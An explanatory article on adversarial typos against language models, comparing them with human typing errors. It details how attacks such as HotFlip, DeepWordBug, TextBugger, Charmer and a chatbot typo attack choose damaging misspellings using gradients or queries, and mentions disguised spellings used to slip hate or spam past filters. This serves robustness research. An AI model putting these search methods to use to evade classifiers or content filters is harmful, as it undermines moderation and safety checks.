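# Adversarial typos and human typing errors: how alike they are, and what the difference says about risk

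## What is an adversarial typo, and what would make it natural?

An adversarial typo is a spelling change that a search algorithm picks because it makes a particular language model fail. Much of the research has targeted classifiers, programs that assign a text a label such as "sports" or "negative review". The change is often a single letter, so an adversarial typo can look much like an everyday typing error. How alike they are matters because a model may still work well for ordinary typists if it fails only on rare, carefully picked misspellings, but not if it fails on common ones.

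A news item reports that Soweto, the South African township, "marks its 100th birthday on Tuesday in a mood of optimism". A typist who hits the key to the right of "d" would turn "mood" into "moof". In *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2018), a search algorithm chose the letter and produced "mooP", which changed the classifier's label from World (57% confidence) to Sci/Tech (95%). In another item, replacing one p in "opposition" with a capital B changed the label from World (75%) to Business (94%).

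"Moof" and "mooP" both replace the last letter of "mood", but f is next to d on the keyboard, while a capital P takes the other hand and the shift key. "Moof" may or may not have fooled the classifier too. The search needs only one spelling that works, and it uses the model's internals to calculate which letter change should raise the model's error most.

### Four edits and a distance

Spelling researchers commonly describe misspellings with four character edits: inserting a letter, deleting one, substituting one for another, and swapping two adjacent letters. The textbook chapter *Spelling Correction and the Noisy Channel* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates them with the string "acress", which is one edit away from six English words. The table gives the edit for each word and estimates how often typists make that edit when the chance arises. The estimates are based on error counts that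 researchers at AT&T Bell Laboratories published in 1990.

| Intended word | Edit that produces "acress" | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|
| actress | delete t | 0.000117 |
| acres | insert s | 0.0000321 or 0.0000342, depending on the position |
| across | substitute e for o | 0.0000093 |
| caress | swap c and a | 0.00000164 |
| cress | insert a | 0.00000144 |
| access | substitute r for c | 0.000000209 |

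The edit distance between two strings is the smallest number of edits that turns one into the other. The version that counts a swap as a single edit is called Damerau-Levenshtein distance; without swaps, turning "caress" into "acress" would take two edits. All six words in the table are one edit from "acress", yet dropping the t of "actress" is about 560 times as likely as typing r for the second c of "access". Edit distance measures how much of a word has changed, not whether a person would change it that way.

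Attackers usually work under an edit budget, a cap on how much they may alter. Ebrahimi and colleagues capped theirs at 10% of the characters in a document. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020), a paper on defending models against typos, allowed one edit in every word, which is generous because an attacker could alter every word in the text.

The four edits suit alphabets that people type letter by letter. Many people who write Chinese or Japanese type sounds that software converts into characters, and the conversion introduces its own errors. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) points out that most robustness research has focused on English, with little attention to these errors.

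### What the model receives

Most current language models process text as subword tokens, which are pieces of words from a fixed list, rather than as letters. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into these tokens, and the model receives a number for each one. Common words tend to have their own token, while rarer words are split into several. A misspelled word is usually not on the list, so the tokenizer splits it into pieces that are.

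In *Adv-BERT*, Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues (2020) tested BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. One of their examples comes from a film reviewer who complains that a subject like this "should inspire reaction in its audience". Typing d for e gives "inspird". A person still sees six correct letters out of seven, but BERT's tokenizer splits the word into "ins", "pi" and "rd", none of which is related in meaning to "inspire".

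"Inspird" is an adversarial typo because Sun and colleagues used the model's own calculations to choose "inspire" as the word to misspell. They took their misspellings from keyboard errors, and this one is an easy slip to make because d sits just below e. A typo is adversarial because of how it came about, so it may or may not look like one a person would make.

The position of the edit matters too. An extra s at the end of "robustness" leaves BERT with robust, ness and s, so most of the word stays intact. An extra s near the start of "assembly" is more disruptive. In an example from *LiteToken* (2026), a study of rare tokens, it turns a single token into ass and sembly. *TokSuite* (2025), which compares tokenizers, reports that typos tend to do more harm when a tokenizer has many whole-word tokens, because one wrong character splits a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces. Tokenizers that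 use smaller pieces split the correct and incorrect spellings more similarly.

Broken tokens don't always do much harm. In the *LiteToken* tests, altered spellings lowered the accuracy of two open models from Alibaba, Qwen-3-8B and Qwen-3-32B, by only 1.78% and 0.98%. Typos can also affect models that work from letters. The classifier that HotFlip attacked built its representation of each word character by character, and Ebrahimi and colleagues found that a single edit often moved a word's representation close to those of words with different meanings. The nearest word to "loral", from "local", was "moral", and the nearest to "owered", from "lowered", was "powered".

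### Average case and worst case

How well a model copes with typos depends on which typos the tester tries. Jones and colleagues set out the standard measures. Let $f$ be the model, $x$ a text and $y$ its right answer, and let $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equal 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false. Accuracy on clean text is the expected value of $\mathbf{1}[f(x)=y]$ over the texts of the task. For average-case accuracy, add a distribution $D(x)$ that says how often each misspelled version $\tilde{x}$ of the text turns up:

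$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{avg}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}\sim D(x)}\;\mathbf{1}[f(\tilde{x})=y]$$

Worst-case accuracy, which Jones and colleagues call robust accuracy, has no distribution of errors in it. It has a set $B(x)$ of allowed versions, and a text counts as right only if the model is right on every one of them:

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{worst}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\min_{\tilde{x}\in B(x)}\;\mathbf{1}[f(\tilde{x})=y]$$

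Suppose a test has 1,000 sentences, each with 200 allowed misspellings, and the model fails on exactly one of the 200 for each sentence. If all 200 are equally likely, the model's average-case accuracy is 99.5%, but its worst-case accuracy is zero.

Worst-case accuracy is never higher than average-case accuracy for errors that stay inside $B(x)$, because a minimum can't exceed an average. The gap between the two depends on how much weight $D(x)$ gives to the misspellings that make the model fail. If people made the one harmful misspelling in the example nine times out of ten, average-case accuracy would be 10%, and the worst-case score would be a fair warning. If they made it once in a million times, the score would be almost irrelevant to ordinary typing. Telling which case holds requires evidence about what people type, which neither formula provides.

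Few researchers compute the true minimum because there are too many versions to check. With one edit allowed in every word, a ten-word sentence with 50 options per word has nearly $10^{17}$ versions. Instead, researchers usually run a search and report accuracy on the versions it finds. Jones and colleagues note that this gives only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, since the search may miss a version that breaks the model. Many papers also report an attack success rate, the share of the model's correct answers that become wrong after the attack. If a model has 90% accuracy before an attack with a 50% success rate, its accuracy falls to 45%.

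Average-case tests use random typos, which are edits drawn by a fixed rule that does not depend on the model. The rule can be as crude as making every letter equally likely, or it can imitate human typing errors. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) imitates them with a typo generator based on each language's real keyboard layout, and tests 18 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families. Such a generator is still a guess at $D(x)$, so the accuracy of the resulting average depends on how close the guess is.

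Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can at most send it inputs and see the outputs. HotFlip is a white-box method. NIST says the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a system against worst-case adversaries, and it considers black-box attacks more practical.

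### Three meanings of "natural"

Researchers call a misspelling "natural" to mean that a person might have made it, that a reader wouldn't suspect that a computer made it, or that the text keeps its meaning. A misspelling can have any one of these properties without the others.

Plausibility is how likely a person is to produce the misspelling by accident. A standard measure of it is $P(x \mid w)$, the probability of typing the string $x$ when the intended word is $w$. This measure comes from the noisy channel model, which treats a misspelling as a correct word that was distorted during writing. To estimate the probability of a substitution such as e for o, one counts how often people made it in a large collection of errors and divides by how often they had an o to type. The probabilities in the "acress" table come from this kind of calculation. Jurafsky and Martin concede that a perfect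 model would also have to account for who was typing, including whether the typist was left-handed.

Suspicion is a reader's belief that a computer altered the text. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) list the absence of suspicion as one of four conditions that an attack may have to meet. They stress that suspicion depends on context, since a sentence that seems normal in a small child's homework may look very odd in an academic paper. A reader can also notice an error without suspecting a computer. In *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) point out that readers can always tell two spellings apart side by side, whereas two versions of an image can be indistinguishable. They treat suspicion as a matter of degree. In one of their examples, an attack changed "graced" to "gaced" in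 a film review, and they judge that a reader might well take the change for a typing slip.

An edit preserves meaning if readers take the same meaning from the text afterward, or if they give it the same label. The two usually go together, but Morris and colleagues give an exception. In a task that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English, changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. They say that a character edit preserves meaning as long as readers can correct the misspelling in their heads.

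"MooP" probably passes that last test, since most readers will see "mood" in it, but it fails on plausibility because hardly anyone would type it. Other typos are plausible but lose the meaning. Swapping the first two letters of "unclear" turns "unclear risks" into "nuclear risks", a slip any fast typist could make and a reader would have no reason to suspect. Jurafsky and Martin call misspellings that form another word real-word errors, and cite estimates that they make up 25% to 40% of all spelling errors. Readers can often work out the intended word from context, as when somebody is leaving "in about fifteen minuets", but not always.

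HotFlip allows a change to a word only if the result is not in the vocabulary, because turning one real word into another is more likely to alter the meaning. This rule is sensible if the aim is to keep the right answer fixed. But people do mistype one real word as another, and the attack cannot produce those errors, which makes it less like human typing.

Published studies often test one property and speak of naturalness in general, or use no human readers at all. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, distinguish "validity", whether people still see the same label or meaning, from "naturalness", whether they think a human produced the text. Their naturalness criteria include suspicion, grammar, clarity of meaning and whether readers can spot the altered words. Of the 16 earlier papers they tabulated, six had tested both validity and some aspect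 of naturalness on people, and five of those six used fewer than ten participants. Their criteria did not include plausibility, which depends on how people actually write rather than on whether readers think a text looks human-written.

### Accidents and choices

Plausibility concerns accidental errors, but many human misspellings are deliberate. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in their survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, describe writers who stretch "wow" into "woooooooooooo" for emphasis, and others who disguise words to get hateful messages or spam past automatic filters. Writing "cl0sed" with a zero hardly slows a human reader, which makes it a useful disguise. Some sociolinguists reject the word "misspelling" for such forms and speak of spelling variation. Sperduti and Moreo found no agreed definition of "misspelling" in linguistics or computing.

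Some linguists divide accidental misspellings into "errors", which writers make because they don't know better, such as "dessert" for "desert", and "mistakes", which they make because they are tired or careless. Both count as human typing errors when judging plausibility, because the writer didn't intend them. People also write "cl0sed", but they misspell it deliberately.

The difference affects what counts as evidence. A researcher who gathers odd spellings from social media and labels them all "human errors" will include disguised spellings that people invented to defeat a classifier, which will make adversarial typos look more like accidents than they are. The usual label for such data, "natural misspellings", doesn't solve the problem. Sperduti and Moreo note that some of the data under that label is a hybrid, in which experimenters insert genuine misspellings from a list into clean sentences,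 so the placement is artificial.

Deliberate misspellings also make it harder to separate human errors from adversarial ones. Someone who tries one spelling after another until a post gets past a filter is running a black-box search by hand.

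## How does a search find the most damaging typo?

Even a short sentence can be misspelled in thousands of ways, far more than the dozen or so that a person trying to get a post past a filter might test by hand. In a sentence of 100 characters, one edit can replace or delete any character, or insert a new one at any of 101 points. With an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, this gives more than 5,000 versions, and two edits give over ten million. Search methods differ mainly in how they avoid testing most of these versions.

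*Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) follows a framework from Morris and colleagues and divides attacks of this kind into four parts: a goal that defines success, a set of permitted edits, a method for searching among them, and constraints on the result. The permitted edits and the constraints limit how strange a typo can be. Within those limits, the search looks for damaging typos, whether or not anyone would type them.

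### HotFlip: estimating the damage from gradients

HotFlip is designed to raise the classifier's loss, $J(x,y)$, which measures how badly the model does on a text $x$ with correct label $y$. The loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label. In the Soweto item, the classifier gave World a probability of 57%, for a loss of 0.56. With "mooP" in place of "mood", it gave Sci/Tech 95%, so World had at most 5% and the loss was about 3 or more.

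This classifier receives each character as a one-hot vector, a list with one slot for every symbol in the alphabet. The character's own slot holds a 1 and all the others hold 0. If the alphabet were just a, b and c, the letter b would be (0, 1, 0). Changing b to c subtracts 1 from the second slot and adds 1 to the third, so the change is the vector (0, −1, 1). Ebrahimi and colleagues call such a change a flip.

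The search then needs to know how a flip would affect the loss. A gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes as an input number changes, and it has an entry for every slot, including those of letters that aren't in the text. For a flip from letter $a$ to letter $b$ at position $j$ of word $i$, the estimated change in loss is the gradient at the new letter minus the gradient at the old one:

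$$\Delta J \approx \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_{ij}^{(b)}}-\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_{ij}^{(a)}}$$

HotFlip computes this difference for every letter at every position and picks the flip with the largest one. The table shows this calculation for a few flips of "mood", using gradients invented for illustration.

| Flip | Result | Gradient at new letter (invented) | Gradient at old letter (invented) | Estimated change in loss |
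|---|---|---|---|---|
| last letter, d to n | moon | 1.9 | 0.2 | +1.7 |
| last letter, d to P | mooP | 1.6 | 0.2 | +1.4 |
| first letter, m to n | nood | 0.4 | −0.3 | +0.7 |
| last letter, d to f | moof | 0.5 | 0.2 | +0.3 |
| last letter, d to x | moox | −0.1 | 0.2 | −0.3 |

"Moon" has the highest estimate, but HotFlip's rule against forming words in the vocabulary excludes it, so the search would choose "mooP". "Moof" has a much lower estimate, and being an easy slip doesn't raise it, because the formula doesn't include anything about keyboards.

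This method is fast because it needs only one forward pass, to compute the loss, and one backward pass, to compute the gradients, to estimate how much every possible flip would change the loss. Measuring the actual changes would take a separate forward pass for each flip.

The estimates can be wrong because, as Roth and colleagues point out, they assume that the loss is close to a straight line around the original text and that everything else in the text stays fixed. A flip changes a slot from 0 to 1, which is a large step for a straight-line approximation. Roth and colleagues think that neither assumption holds in most cases, but that the search usually finds a successful attack anyway. They also describe a compromise in which the attacker uses gradients to shortlist edits and then measures the real loss for each one.

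Insertions and deletions are harder to express as flips because they move the letters that follow. Deleting the c from "local" puts a in the third position, l in the fourth and an empty slot in the fifth, so HotFlip treats the deletion as three flips and adds up their estimates. Insertions work the same way, except that the letters shift right. A chain of many flips could get a high total from their number alone, so Ebrahimi and colleagues divide the total by the length of the combined change vector, which is $\sqrt{2N}$ for $N$ flips because each flip contributes one −1 and one +1. In their tests, the search chose plain flips around 80% of the time, and deletions about twice as often as insertions.

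A text often needs more than one edit before the label changes. A greedy search makes the best single edit, recomputes the gradients and repeats, but the best first edit may not belong to the best pair. HotFlip therefore uses beam search, which keeps several partly edited texts at each step, ten in this case, and extends all of them. It ranks them by the sum of their estimated changes. If $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ are three successive edits, $x_0$ is the original text, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the texts after one and two edits, the score is

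$$\mathrm{score}(c_1,c_2,c_3)=\frac{\partial J(x_0)}{\partial c_1}+\frac{\partial J(x_1)}{\partial c_2}+\frac{\partial J(x_2)}{\partial c_3}$$

With a beam of width $b$ and a budget of $r$ edits, the search takes about $br$ forward passes and as many backward ones. Testing every flip directly would take about $brL|V|$ forward passes, where $L$ is the number of characters in the text and $|V|$ is the size of the alphabet. For a news item of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70 symbols, a budget of 10% allows 20 edits. With a beam of width 10, HotFlip then takes about 200 passes in each direction, while direct testing would take about 2.8 million forward passes. The search rarely used the whole budget. On average, it changed 4.18% of the characters to make the classifier choose a wrong label with at least 50% confidence.

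The vocabulary rule is HotFlip's only restriction on what a misspelling can look like. The search can edit any letter of a word and use capitals and punctuation, as in "pas!t" for "past". Ebrahimi and colleagues used human readers to test whether the edited texts kept their meaning, but they did not try to imitate typists.

### Ranking the words first: DeepWordBug and TextBugger

HotFlip needs access to the model's internals. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) note in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* that its gradients are useful only against character-level models, which take individual letters as input. BERT takes subword tokens instead, so it has no slots for individual letters.

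Black-box attacks avoid both problems by sending texts to the model and reading its scores. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) introduced one called DeepWordBug in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*. It finds the words that matter most to the classifier's original prediction, then misspells them to lower the score for that prediction.

Gao and colleagues proposed several ways to score a word, and illustrated them with "favorite" in "This is definitely my favorite restaurant":

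- The Replace-1 score compares the model's output on the full sentence with its output when an "unknown word" marker stands in for "favorite".
- The temporal head score compares "This is definitely my favorite" with "This is definitely my".
- The temporal tail score compares "favorite restaurant" with "restaurant" alone.
- The combined score adds the head score to a weighted tail score.

The head and tail scores suit recurrent networks, an older type of language model that reads a text one word at a time. DeepWordBug goes down the ranking and makes a random edit in each word, by swapping two adjacent letters, substituting a random letter, deleting a letter or inserting a random one. It stops when it reaches the edit budget, an edit distance of 30 in the main experiments. In spam-detection emails averaging 190 words, this meant misspelling about 16% of the words.

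One of the two models that Gao and colleagues targeted looked up each word in a fixed dictionary and mapped any misspelling outside it to the same "unknown" entry. "Texm" and "Tem", as misspellings of "Team", were therefore identical to the model. This means the attack can choose letters at random and only has to search for the right words to change. Scoring the words takes at most on the order of $n$ queries for a text of $n$ words, and the random edits need none. Against this model, the best of the black-box scores picked more damaging words than gradients did. Gao and colleagues suggest that a gradient is a poor measure of how much a word matters.

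DeepWordBug has no rule against forming real words. Gao and colleagues argue that its edits will seldom produce one, because seven letters can form about 8 billion strings while a dictionary often has no more than 50,000 words. But the attack makes a single edit to an existing word rather than drawing a string at random, and a single edit can turn short words in particular into many other real words. For example, "cat" can become "car", "cut", "bat" or "cart".

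Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TextBugger*, kept the idea of ranking words but made the choice of edit part of the search. Their black-box version begins by classifying each sentence of a document separately. It sets aside sentences whose label differs from the document's, and starts with the one that the model labels most confidently. Within that sentence, it deletes each word in turn to see how far the model's confidence falls. It then takes the most important word and tries five changes:

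- insert a space, as in "aw ful";
- delete a letter other than the first or last;
- swap two adjacent letters, again leaving the first and last alone;
- substitute a lookalike character, such as @ for a, or the letter on a neighbouring key;
- replace the whole word with one of similar meaning, such as "silly" for "foolish".

The attack keeps whichever change most lowers the model's confidence in the correct label, then moves on to the next word. It stops when the model's predicted label changes. A white-box version ranks the words by gradients and then tries the same five changes.

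The sooner the attack succeeds, the fewer queries it needs. For a review with ten sentences, it might need ten queries to rank the sentences, 20 to rank the words of the first sentence, and 15 to misspell three of them, or about 45 in all. Keeping the number low mattered because Li and colleagues were attacking commercial services, such as Google's and Amazon's, that limited free use.

TextBugger uses a similarity score rather than a fixed limit on the number of edits. A separate language model converts the original and edited texts into vectors, and the attack stops if their similarity drops to 0.8 or below, where 1 means identical. The score estimates whether the edits preserve the text's meaning and doesn't measure whether a person would make the same error.

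Only some of its other rules resemble typing errors. Li and colleagues justify swapping letters as a common result of typing quickly, and replacing a letter with one from a neighbouring key also suggests a slip of the finger. Replacing "a" with "@" is a deliberate misspelling, and replacing "foolish" with "silly" isn't a misspelling at all. They allow swaps only in words of more than four letters. They allow inserted spaces only in words of fewer than six letters, since a space might split a longer word into two real ones, but their example "f oolish" breaks this limit.

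### Testing every permitted edit

If few enough edits are permitted, an attacker can test them all. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) did this in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* to measure how well their defence worked, with the worst-case accuracy defined earlier as their objective.

The attack can make four kinds of edit: swapping two adjacent letters, dropping a letter, adding one, or replacing one with a neighbour on the keyboard. It changes only the inner letters of a word, and it skips words of fewer than four characters and stopwords, which are very common words such as "the" and "with". These rules are based on reading research which found that people can understand text with jumbled inner letters if the first and last letters are right. One typo the attack found is "beuatiful" for "beautiful".

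The seven inner letters of "beautiful" allow six swaps, seven deletions and about 30 substitutions with neighbouring keys. A new letter can go in eight places, which makes 208 insertions if any of the 26 letters is allowed. That gives about 250 versions in total. More than four-fifths of them are insertions, so the keyboard rule applies to only a small part of what the search can try.

For a one-edit attack, Pruthi and colleagues try the permitted edits until one changes the model's answer or none are left. Because this search finds a damaging edit whenever one exists, their one-edit score is the exact worst case under these rules.

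Checking every combination of two edits this way would take too many queries. A sentence with eight words like "beautiful" has about 2,000 versions with one edit, but around 1.75 million with edits to two words. Pruthi and colleagues instead keep the single edit that left the model least confident, then try every edit on the other seven words, which takes under 4,000 queries in total. This search can miss two edits that do little separately but together make the model fail, so, as they acknowledge, their score for two edits is only an upper bound on the model's robustness.

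### Charmer: choosing the position before the letter

Abad Rocamora and colleagues designed the Charmer attack to work on longer texts and larger alphabets without testing every edit. It first looks for the places where an edit would do the most damage, then chooses which character to put there.

Charmer treats all edits alike by putting an empty placeholder before, between and after the characters of the text. A text of $|S|$ characters then has $2|S|+1$ positions, so "Hello" has 11, five for its letters and six for placeholders. Replacing a letter with another letter is a substitution, replacing it with a placeholder is a deletion, and replacing a placeholder with a letter is an insertion. A swap takes two edits under this scheme.

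Charmer's objective is to raise the gap between the strongest wrong label and the right one:

$$\mathcal{L}(f(S),y)=\max_{\hat{y}\neq y} f(S)_{\hat{y}}-f(S)_{y}$$

Here $f(S)_y$ is the model's score for label $y$ on the text $S$. Once the gap rises above zero, the model gives the wrong answer. The search repeats these steps:

1. Put a space in each position in turn and record the loss. If the position already holds a space, delete it instead.
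2. Keep the 20 positions with the highest loss.
3. Try every character in the alphabet, and deletion, at each of those positions.
4. Make the edit with the highest loss, and stop if the model's answer is now wrong.

The film reviews in Abad Rocamora and colleagues' tests had about 214 positions on average. With an alphabet of 70 characters, testing every character at every position would take about 15,000 queries per edit. Charmer needs about 1,600, with 214 for the first step and 1,420 for the third. A faster version keeps only the best position and needs fewer than 300. Both versions assume that where a space does damage, some other character would too. The researchers checked this by picking positions at random instead, which worked much less well. Keeping more than 20 positions brought little gain.

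Charmer can also attack a chatbot used as a classifier. It places the review between two pieces of instruction and reads the probability the model assigns to each label as the next token. Because each query to a large model takes a lot of computation, Abad Rocamora and colleagues used the fast version against Llama 2, a chat model that Meta released in 2023. They also hid each token in turn before the attack to find which parts of the text were worth attacking.

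Charmer could make up to 10 edits, or 20 for the longer news items, but attacks on BERT with film reviews needed only 1.47 on average. The standard version has no rules to make the edits look human, and it can put any character that occurs in the dataset anywhere in the text, including a space in the middle of a word.

### Typos in a chatbot's question

Classifiers choose among a few labels, so it's easy to define a wrong answer. A chatbot that solves a maths problem in several steps can go wrong in countless ways. In the Adversarial Typo Attack, Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors*, get around this by choosing one bad answer in advance: "Sorry, I'm unable to answer the question." The search looks for typos that make this reply more likely. If $T$ is the reply and $Q_{\mathrm{adv}}$ the misspelled question, it minimizes

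$$\mathcal{L}(T\mid Q_{\mathrm{adv}})=-\log p(T\mid Q_{\mathrm{adv}})$$

The attack uses gradients to find the most influential words in the question and picks one of them at random. It then picks a random letter from that word and a random typing error for that letter. It repeats these random choices to build a batch of $B$ misspelled questions, runs the model on all of them, and keeps the one with the lowest loss. The next edit starts from that question. Each edit takes one gradient calculation and $B$ forward passes. Gan and colleagues tested limits of one, two, four and eight edits.

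An attack was counted as successful if the model got the problem wrong, but the search uses refusal as a stand-in for a wrong answer and selects typos that make a refusal more likely. A typo that makes the model miscount would serve the attacker just as well, but the search would pass over it unless it also made a refusal more likely.

This attack is the most explicit of the six about imitating typists. Gan and colleagues limited the edits to what they considered common keyboard errors: hitting a neighbouring key, typing a letter twice, leaving one out, and adding extra spaces. They excluded random capitals and numbers substituted for letters because readers notice them easily. The results include "szfe" for "safe" and "beec" for "beef", which a hurried typist could produce.

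Other examples are less convincing. Gan and colleagues describe the space error as hitting the space bar more than once between words, but their published questions include "object ve", in which a space has replaced the i of "objective". The attack also has no rule against typos that produce real words. In a multiple-choice question about which property an objective should not have, it changed the option "Time-bound" to "Tie-bound". The intended answer was "Broad", but a reader who took the new wording literally could argue for "Tie-bound" too.

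The search needs gradients, so Gan and colleagues could run it only on open models. To test larger and closed models, including GPT-4, they reused questions that the search had misspelled to make Mistral-7B, a small open model, answer wrongly. Because the search didn't choose those typos for GPT-4, GPT-4's results are weak evidence of how much the most damaging typos would hurt it.

### What the rules leave out

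Most of these rules, including HotFlip's ban on real words and Pruthi and colleagues' ban on changing first and last letters, are meant to help readers understand the text, and they don't make an error more plausible. For example, "inspird" is an easy slip, but Pruthi and colleagues' rules exclude it because the edit is at the end of the word.

Neighbouring-key rules produce more plausible typos, but they cover only slips of the finger, not errors that come from confusing similar vowels or not knowing a spelling. They exclude typing e for o, which turns "across" into "acress", because the two keys are far apart. Yet by the estimates in the "acress" table, the rate at which people type e for an intended o is about 44 times the rate at which they type r for an intended c.

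Researchers also disagree about whether the rules are realistic for someone who intends to deceive a model. Jones and colleagues tested their own defence under much the same restrictions as Pruthi and colleagues. Abad Rocamora and colleagues list five rules that the two papers share: never edit the same word twice, never change the first letter, never change the last letter, never edit words of fewer than four characters, and change only lowercase English letters. They object that a real attacker has no reason to obey these rules. In their view, an attacker can make one word unreadable if the sentence still makes sense, and defences that rely on the rules give false reassurance.

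That objection is strong for security, where the attacker chooses what to type, but much weaker for ordinary use, where people make typos by accident. But even the strictest rules here only determine which edits are allowed. The search then picks the most damaging allowed edit, however rarely people make it.

The table compares the rules for character edits. TextBugger's whole-word replacements are left out.

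| Attack | Neighbouring keys only | Inner letters only | Short words spared | Real words barred | Edit budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | No | No | No | Yes | 10% of characters |
| DeepWordBug | No | No | No | No | Edit distance of 30 |
| TextBugger | For substitutions, but lookalikes also allowed | For deletions and swaps | For swaps, words of four letters or fewer | No, but no spaces in words of six letters or more | No fixed number; similarity must stay above 0.8 |
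| Pruthi and colleagues | For substitutions | Yes | Yes, under four characters; also stopwords | No | One or two edits |
| Charmer | No | No | No | No | 10 edits, or 20 for news items |
| Adversarial Typo Attack | For substitutions | No | No | No | One, two, four or eight edits |

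## Do people make the errors that attacks choose?

"Inspird" and "szfe" look like ordinary slips, while "mooP" and "pas!t" do not. Judging more than a handful of examples takes data on how people misspell words. Typists fix many of their errors before anyone else sees them, so an error reaches a model only if someone types it and then leaves it in:

$$P(\text{error reaches the model})=P(\text{typed})\times P(\text{not corrected}\mid\text{typed})$$

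*How Are Spelling Errors Generated and Corrected?* (Baba and Suzuki, 2012) compares the errors people fix with the errors they leave in. Baba and Suzuki paid online workers to describe photographs, or to guess what the person or animal in one was saying, and logged every keystroke. The workers could correct themselves only with the backspace key, so the logs captured each error along with its correction, giving 44,104 English pairs. For the errors people leave in, Baba and Suzuki took 10,608 pairs from two lists of common misspellings, one of them Wikipedia's. The comparison is imperfect because the lists collect misspellings that many people repeat and are likely to miss one-off slips.

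### Type of edit and position in the word

Substitutions were the most common error in the keystroke logs, and deletions in the lists. Baba and Suzuki conclude that writers notice a wrong letter more easily than a missing one. The mix of errors also varies with skill. Dhakal, Feit and colleagues (2018), in *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes*, cite older research in which skilled typists added or dropped letters more often than they substituted them, while novices did the opposite. In their own study, about 169,000 volunteers copied 15 sentences each, and they report in their summary that slower typists were especially prone to typing a wrong letter.

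HotFlip's edits were roughly 80% substitutions, 13% deletions and 7% insertions. Such a high share of substitutions is more typical of novice typists' errors than of the errors writers leave in finished text. HotFlip also has no single operation for swapping adjacent letters. But the type of edit alone is weak evidence of whether a person would make the error, because "moof" and "mooP" are both substitutions in "mood".

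The errors people type and the errors that survive differ more in where they occur in a word. In the logs, deletions were most common at the first letter, and insertions and substitutions tended to occur at the beginning and the end. In the lists, all types of error were more common in the middle. Baba and Suzuki's explanation is that people remember the beginnings and ends of words best, so they catch errors there.

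Pruthi and colleagues don't allow edits to a word's first or last letter, so their edits happen to fall where people's typing errors tend to go uncorrected. HotFlip has no such rule, and the edits Ebrahimi and colleagues list for it include "owered" for "lowered" and "hips" for "ships", which both drop the first letter. People often make that error but tend to fix it. "Actr" for "actor" drops a middle letter and would be more likely to go uncorrected.

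### Distance between keys

The published HotFlip examples include five substitutions: P for d in "mood", B for p in "opposition", l for A in "Alps", n for k in "talk" and r for c in "local". None of these pairs are neighbouring keys on a standard English keyboard.

Two of them also put a capital inside a lower-case word. Typists do produce stray capitals, for instance by holding the shift key too long and typing "THe", but holding shift too long doesn't explain "mooP" or "oBposition", which both start in lower case. Baba and Suzuki converted all their data to lower case, so they couldn't measure how common stray capitals are.

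A substitution between distant keys can still be a human error, as "acress" for "across" showed. The lists contain many misspellings in which one vowel replaces another, such as "visable" for "visible", and many in which the wrong letter looks like the right one, such as "yoqa" for "yoga". In the logs, typists often typed a letter that was due later in the word, as in "puclic" for "public". None of these examples involves neighbouring keys. One of HotFlip's five substitutions follows the same pattern as "puclic", because the l that replaces the A in "llps" is the next letter of "Alps". The other four substituted letters don't occur later in their words. B sounds like p, but confusing the sounds wouldn't explain the capital.

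### Which words the errors hit

An attack targets the words that most affect the model's output, whereas a typist's slips have nothing to do with the model. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* cites older work reporting that longer words attract more typos. Baba and Suzuki found that writers are more likely to miss a dropped letter if it was one of a pair, as in "tomorow". Some of the words people tend to mistype can also be words an attack would target. "Embarrassing" is long, has two double letters, and would probably have a large effect on a model's output for a film review. "Bad" would have a large effect too, but it offers far fewer chances for a slip.

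Even when an adversarial typo is an easy slip to make, it is less plausible as a human error because it has to fall on a particular word. Someone typing the same film review could naturally write "inspird" for "inspire", but could just as easily mistype any other word instead.

### MulTypo: a model of slips on a keyboard

To put numbers on this, one needs a model of how people mistype. MulTypo, the typo generator from the multilingual study, is an example. It adds typos to a clean text one at a time:

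1. It picks a word with a probability proportional to the square root of the word's length, so an eight-letter word is about 1.4 times as likely as a four-letter word. It skips one-letter words and numbers.
2. It picks one of the four edits. Insertions have a 15.25% chance, and replacements, deletions and swaps have 28.25% each.
3. It picks a position in the word. The first letter has a weight of zero, the second has 0.1, the last has 0.2, and the weights rise evenly in between.
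4. It makes the edit. A replacement uses the key immediately to the left or right on the same row, and an insertion adds one of those keys after the correct letter. A swap is allowed only if different hands type the two letters.
5. It halves the word's weight so that the next typo will probably fall elsewhere, and repeats until it has made enough typos.

Suppose MulTypo adds one typo to the news item about Soweto's birthday. By these settings, the typo has about a 6.3% chance of falling on "mood", a 44.4% chance of falling on its last letter, and a 28.25% chance of being a replacement. The keys on either side of d are s and f, so f has a one-half chance. Leaving aside the redraws that follow an invalid edit, this gives

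$$P(\text{moof})\approx 0.063\times 0.444\times 0.2825\times 0.5\approx 0.004$$

or about one in 250. The probability of "mooP" is zero, because P isn't next to d.

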